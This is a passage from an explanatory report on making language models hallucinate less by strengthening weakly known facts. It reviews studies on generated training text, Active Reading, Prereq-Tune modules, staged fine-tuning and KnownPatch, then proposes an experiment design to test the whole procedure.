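The models that read only one biography per person failed the test even though they had memorised the text almost perfectly. More repetition didn't help, as a model with 682 million parameters also failed after reading each biography 1,350 times.

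To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each attribute from the hidden states at several points in a biography. When each person had one biography, the probe for the employer was only about 2% accurate until the token just before the employer's name, where it reached nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding sentences instead of to the person. A question gives the model only the person's name, so it couldn't retrieve the employer. With five varied biographies in random orders, the probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as the model had read the person's name.

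KEEN uses the hidden states of an entity's name, so a low score may mean that the model memorised text about the entity without linking the facts to its name. In that case, rewriting the same text in several ways might help, even if the developer has no new sources.

When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with only one biography each. When some people had varied biographies, accuracy also rose for people who had just one. A developer may therefore not need to rewrite the text about every entity to get some benefit. However, these small models were trained almost entirely on biographies in a few fixed formats, so a model trained on internet text may need fewer rewrites to learn a new fact.

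### Continued pretraining on generated text

A language model can do the rewriting for real topics. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used EntiGraph, which extracts the entities in a document, arranges them in a knowledge graph and has a language model write text based on the graph. They had GPT-4 turn 1.3 million tokens from QuALITY, a collection of texts with multiple-choice questions, into 455 million tokens. They then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on the generated text.

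Each doubling of the amount of generated text raised the model's accuracy on questions about the original texts by about the same number of points. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same experiment, reports that the full 455 million tokens gave 80% of the accuracy gain the model would get from having the source documents available when it answered.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose how to rewrite each document. The model first proposes study strategies, such as putting events on a timeline, linking new facts to familiar ones or writing quiz questions, then applies each one separately to produce new training text. In a second version, the prompt also names the model's eventual task, such as a trivia competition, and the model generates likely questions before choosing its strategies.

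They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with two sets of source documents: Wikipedia articles that answer 3,449 obscure questions from SimpleQA, and companies' financial disclosures. Each rewriting method produced about four billion words. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. Of the financial questions, it includes only those that mainly require finding information.

| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
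|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 4% |
| Original documents, repeated | 16% | 18% |
| Paraphrases | 26% | 44% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% | 44% |
| Active Reading, general | 63% | 66% |
| Active Reading, for a named task | 66% | 61% |
| None, but with the documents in the prompt | 66% | 85% |

On the Wikipedia questions, training with Active Reading worked as well as giving the original model the right documents. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model given the same documents answered 91% correctly, so the smaller model trained with Active Reading had still failed to learn many of the facts.

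Training used over a million generated words per Wikipedia question. The articles contain many other facts, so this isn't the amount needed to teach a single fact, but it is still far more text than a few paraphrases. The base model failed most of these questions before training. Facts that a model already sometimes recalls might need much less text, though Lin and colleagues didn't test them separately.

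Variety in the generated text probably explains much of the difference between methods. In a sample of 100 questions, the text from every method contained nearly all the answers, and the generated questions and answers covered slightly more than Active Reading. Active Reading's text was the least repetitive, and its results kept improving up to four billion words, while the gains from paraphrasing levelled off early. The text doesn't have to come from a larger model. The 8B model reached 66% when it trained on its own text and 62% with text from the 70B model.

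### More facts and other knowledge

Strengthening more facts at once proved harder. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles to the training set, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. Limited storage capacity seems unlikely to be the reason, because a later part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model with seven billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

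Lin and colleagues largely solved the problem by raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0003 and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. The higher learning rate initially damaged other abilities, including accuracy on Natural Questions. As they increased the share of ordinary text, accuracy recovered on both Natural Questions and the target questions. In the largest run, only 2.5% of the training steps used text about the target articles. Half of the remaining steps used text about other Wikipedia articles, and half used ordinary pretraining text.

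Extra training on the target articles can't explain the recovery, because every run had 5,000 steps on them. Lin and colleagues don't know the cause. The ordinary text may restore an ability the model needs to answer questions, or it may make the model better at absorbing new facts.

The poorly performing models made plausible errors. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one answered Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. The training document mentioned him, so the model had probably learned that he was connected with the award but not when he won it. This error resembles the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues found hard to detect with probes. Partially strengthening weak facts could therefore replace easily detected errors with ones that a map is more likely to miss.

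Lin and colleagues applied Active Reading to all six million Wikipedia articles. They mixed the resulting trillion tokens with a trillion tokens of ordinary text and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the mixture four times. Accuracy rose from 7.3% to 23.5% on SimpleQA, from 29.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions and from 64.3% to 68.5% on TriviaQA. The gains on the last two make widespread forgetting unlikely, at least for facts like those in the tests. But accuracy doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so these figures don't show how much the model hallucinated.

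### Learning facts and skills in separate modules

Continued pretraining strengthens facts before fine-tuning. Other methods change the order of training or separate the facts from the task. These approaches are alternatives to self-distillation and layer freezing, which protect old facts by limiting how much the model changes.

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, developed a method called Prereq-Tune. It uses two LoRA modules, which a developer can attach to a model or remove:

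1. Break the answers in the fine-tuning data into single statements, such as "John Estes was born in 1987", and paraphrase each one several times.
2. Train a knowledge module on these statements while the original model stays fixed.
3. Freeze the knowledge module and leave it attached. Train a skill module on the fine-tuning examples.
4. Remove the knowledge module and use the original model with the skill module.

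The knowledge module already supplies the facts in step 3, so the skill module can learn to write answers from stored facts rather than to guess.

For long answers, Liu and colleagues used invented people and trained several knowledge modules with different facts about each one. For example, one module might contain only Avery Linwood's birth year and another only Linwood's birthplace. The skill module then had to produce a biography that matched the attached knowledge module. These are the results for Llama-3-8B when it wrote biographies of 183 real people:

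| Fine-tuning data and method | Supported claims | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Real people, ordinary fine-tuning | 32.7% | 20.8 |
| Real people, familiar ones only | 41.2% | 15.4 |
| Invented people, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4% | 20.6 |
| Invented people, Prereq-Tune | 45.3% | 16.0 |

The last two rows used the same invented data, so learning the facts first made a difference of 30 points. It beat training only on familiar people by just four points. That simpler method needs a way to identify familiar people, which a map provides.

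Multiplying the columns gives roughly 7 supported and 9 unsupported claims per biography for Prereq-Tune, compared with 7 and 14 for ordinary fine-tuning on real people. So the gain came mostly from writing fewer unsupported claims. On PopQA's short questions, accuracy rose only from 46.4% to 47.9%.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the modules separate facts from skill. They trained two new knowledge modules on conflicting facts about invented people, such as Mira Telka, an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. With either module attached, about 95% of the model's answers matched that module's facts. They then removed the knowledge modules and asked about the invented facts in the fine-tuning data. The model answered 4% correctly, the same as a model that had never seen those facts, while a model fine-tuned the ordinary way on the same data answered 58% correctly.

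Prereq-Tune reduces the harm from unfamiliar examples, but it doesn't strengthen weak facts, because the developer discards the knowledge module. A developer who wants the model to keep the facts could leave that module attached. The test with conflicting facts suggests that the skill module would use its facts, but it doesn't show whether a large module of real facts would interfere with what the model already knows.

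### Training in stages

Gekhman and colleagues found that MaybeKnown facts made the best training set. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, asked whether training on these facts would also improve recall of weaker ones, which the developer could then use in a second stage. They labelled about 169,000 questions with SliCK's categories and proceeded as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on the MaybeKnown facts until test accuracy stops rising.
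2. Label all the facts again.
3. Fine-tune on the facts that are now MaybeKnown, including some that started as WeaklyKnown or Unknown. In each pass, add a random 20% of the facts that are now HighlyKnown, to reduce forgetting.

The first stage changed the labels of facts that were not in the training set. For Qwen2-7B, 31% of WeaklyKnown facts and 3% of Unknown facts moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, but 21% of HighlyKnown facts dropped to a lower category.

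Some of this movement is label noise. When Li and colleagues tested an untrained model twice, about 5% of the facts labelled WeaklyKnown or Unknown moved up by chance, compared with 11% after training. The most convincing improvements are the 3,618 facts that rose to HighlyKnown, because no fact from these two categories did so in the repeated test. In that test, 9% of HighlyKnown facts moved down, all to MaybeKnown, so the forgetting was probably real too.

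| Model | Before fine-tuning | After one stage | After two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 29.93% | 32.98% | 33.80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.55% | 39.16% | 39.59% |

The second stage therefore added less than one point of test accuracy. Longer training on the original MaybeKnown facts didn't produce the same gain for Qwen, and neither did further rounds after the second. The 24% increase in knowledge that Li and colleagues highlight refers to the training questions. The first stage raised the number of HighlyKnown facts by 15,533, and the second raised it by another 3,732, which is 24% of the first increase.

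Relabelling may be more useful than the second stage itself. Training changes which facts are safe to use, so labels made before continued pretraining will be out of date when fine-tuning starts. A developer should label a fresh sample just before fine-tuning and use strengthened facts only if the model can now recall them.

### Adding known facts at the end

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* proposes an even simpler change called KnownPatch, in which the developer trains the model on the new facts first and on a small number of known facts at the end.

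To control what the model knew, the researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, major and university. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining on rephrased biographies and left the other 1,000 unknown. They reserved half of the known people for testing. Each person used as a known training example had 50 versions of their biography in that pretraining text, so the experiment also partly tests whether strengthening facts makes them safer for fine-tuning.

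Fine-tuning on new facts apparently makes a model less accurate on facts it already knew. After fine-tuning on known facts of all four kinds, the model answered 54.9% of the test questions about birth years correctly. When the birth years in the fine-tuning data were all new, this fell to 25.2%, even though the model had learned the tested birth years earlier. Accuracy on a separate set of real-world questions fell from 19.9% to 17.9%. The problem also occurred in larger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, new facts of one kind reduced accuracy on known facts of that kind by an average of 74% relative to its original value.

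A few new facts did relatively little harm if the training set also contained known facts of the same kind. If it contained none, even a small number of new facts caused severe losses. A developer should therefore check the map for each relation separately, since a training set can consist mostly of known facts even when every birth year in it is unknown.

The researchers attribute the errors to a change in attention. As the share of new facts grew, the model put less weight on the person's name when answering and more on the rest of the question. To test this explanation, they penalised changes in the attention layers' outputs during training. The penalty reduced errors on questions of the same kind and on the real-world questions. Yet on the real-world questions, attention to the names fell even further. The attention layers probably contribute to the errors, but reduced attention to names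 can't be the whole explanation.

The errors also spread to questions with similar wording. After the model trained on one reasoning task with new facts, its performance on that task fell by about 26%. It fell by 17% to 19% on similarly worded tasks and by 6% to 7% on differently worded ones. Differences in meaning mattered much less than differences in wording. Kaplan and colleagues found that damage spreads between similar names, so a test for forgetting should include both similar names and similar wording.

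The researchers tested KnownPatch with known facts as 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data and compared it with training on the same examples in random order. At 20%, accuracy on the invented people was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on the real-world questions was slightly higher. Even 5% worked much better than random order. The method also helped with kinds of facts missing from the final examples, so it does more than remind the model of particular answers.

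These tests measured accuracy on old facts, so they don't show how many of the new facts the model still remembers after the final stage. This matters if the developer wants to teach the new facts.

A map can easily supply the known examples for KnownPatch. But strengthening facts through continued pretraining can be risky. In the same study, new facts also damaged old ones during continued pretraining on questions and answers joined into running text. In the longest version, accuracy on known birth years was 82% if the birth years in the text were known and 13% if they were all new. It is safer to mix known facts and ordinary text into the material from the start, as Lin and colleagues did with ordinary text.

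### Testing the whole procedure

None of these studies tests the full sequence of mapping weak topics, strengthening them, fine-tuning the model and measuring hallucination, though they do test parts of it. Sahu and colleagues chose the facts a model was predicted to know least, but didn't measure hallucination or forgetting. Lin and colleagues showed that generated text can greatly improve recall, but didn't use a map to choose the topics. Yang and colleagues found that their generated text is compatible with later instruction tuning. Prereq-Tune and the experiment with invented birth years suggest that fine-tuning does less harm if the model learns the facts first.

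A complete experiment could start with a map of 200 topics and three copies of the same model:

1. **Choose the topics.** Take the 80 weakest topics on the map and randomly choose 40 to strengthen in the first copy. For the second copy, choose 40 of the 200 topics at random. Strengthen none in the third.
2. **Strengthen them.** Generate varied text from documents about the chosen topics, mix it with known facts and ordinary text, and continue pretraining. The third copy gets the same amount of training on ordinary text alone.
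3. **Fine-tune.** Use the same examples and settings for all three copies, and include facts from every topic.
4. **Measure the results.** Count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions before strengthening, after it and after fine-tuning. Use facts and question wordings that did not help to build the map or appear in the fine-tuning data.

The 40 weak topics left untouched in the first copy serve as a control. Some topics look weak partly because of bad luck in the sample, and these will tend to look better on a retest even without training. Random assignment means this affects the strengthened and untouched topics equally.

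The two copies must use equal compute, including the compute used to make the map. If each copy is allotted 1,000 GPU-hours and the map takes 100, the first copy has 900 hours left for generating text and training, while the second has all 1,000. Otherwise the first copy would get 100 extra hours, which would bias the experiment in favour of the map. The researcher should also repeat the random choice several times, since a single draw could happen to include unusually weak or easy topics.

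Testing only the strengthened facts could miss an increase in hallucination elsewhere. Training on generated text makes the names in it more familiar to the model, so the model might answer more questions about facts the text didn't cover, and get them wrong. The test should therefore also include other facts about the same entities, neighbouring topics with similar names or question wording, and distant topics the model knew well before training.

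To judge the overall effect, the researcher can weight each change by how often users ask about those topics. With made-up numbers, the result might look like this:

| Topics | Share of users' questions | Wrong without strengthening | Wrong with strengthening | Effect on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | 5% | 60% | 30% | −1.50 points |
| Neighbouring | 25% | 12% | 15% | +0.75 points |
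| All others | 70% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The error rate on the strengthened topics has halved, but damage to neighbouring topics cancels half the overall benefit.

If the first copy makes fewer errors than the second by this weighted measure, the map was worth the effort of making it. If both do better than the third by the same amount, the generated text helped but the map didn't. Random selection could even lead to fewer errors if few users ask about the weakest topics. In that case, a further comparison could test choosing topics by both error rate and how often users ask about them.
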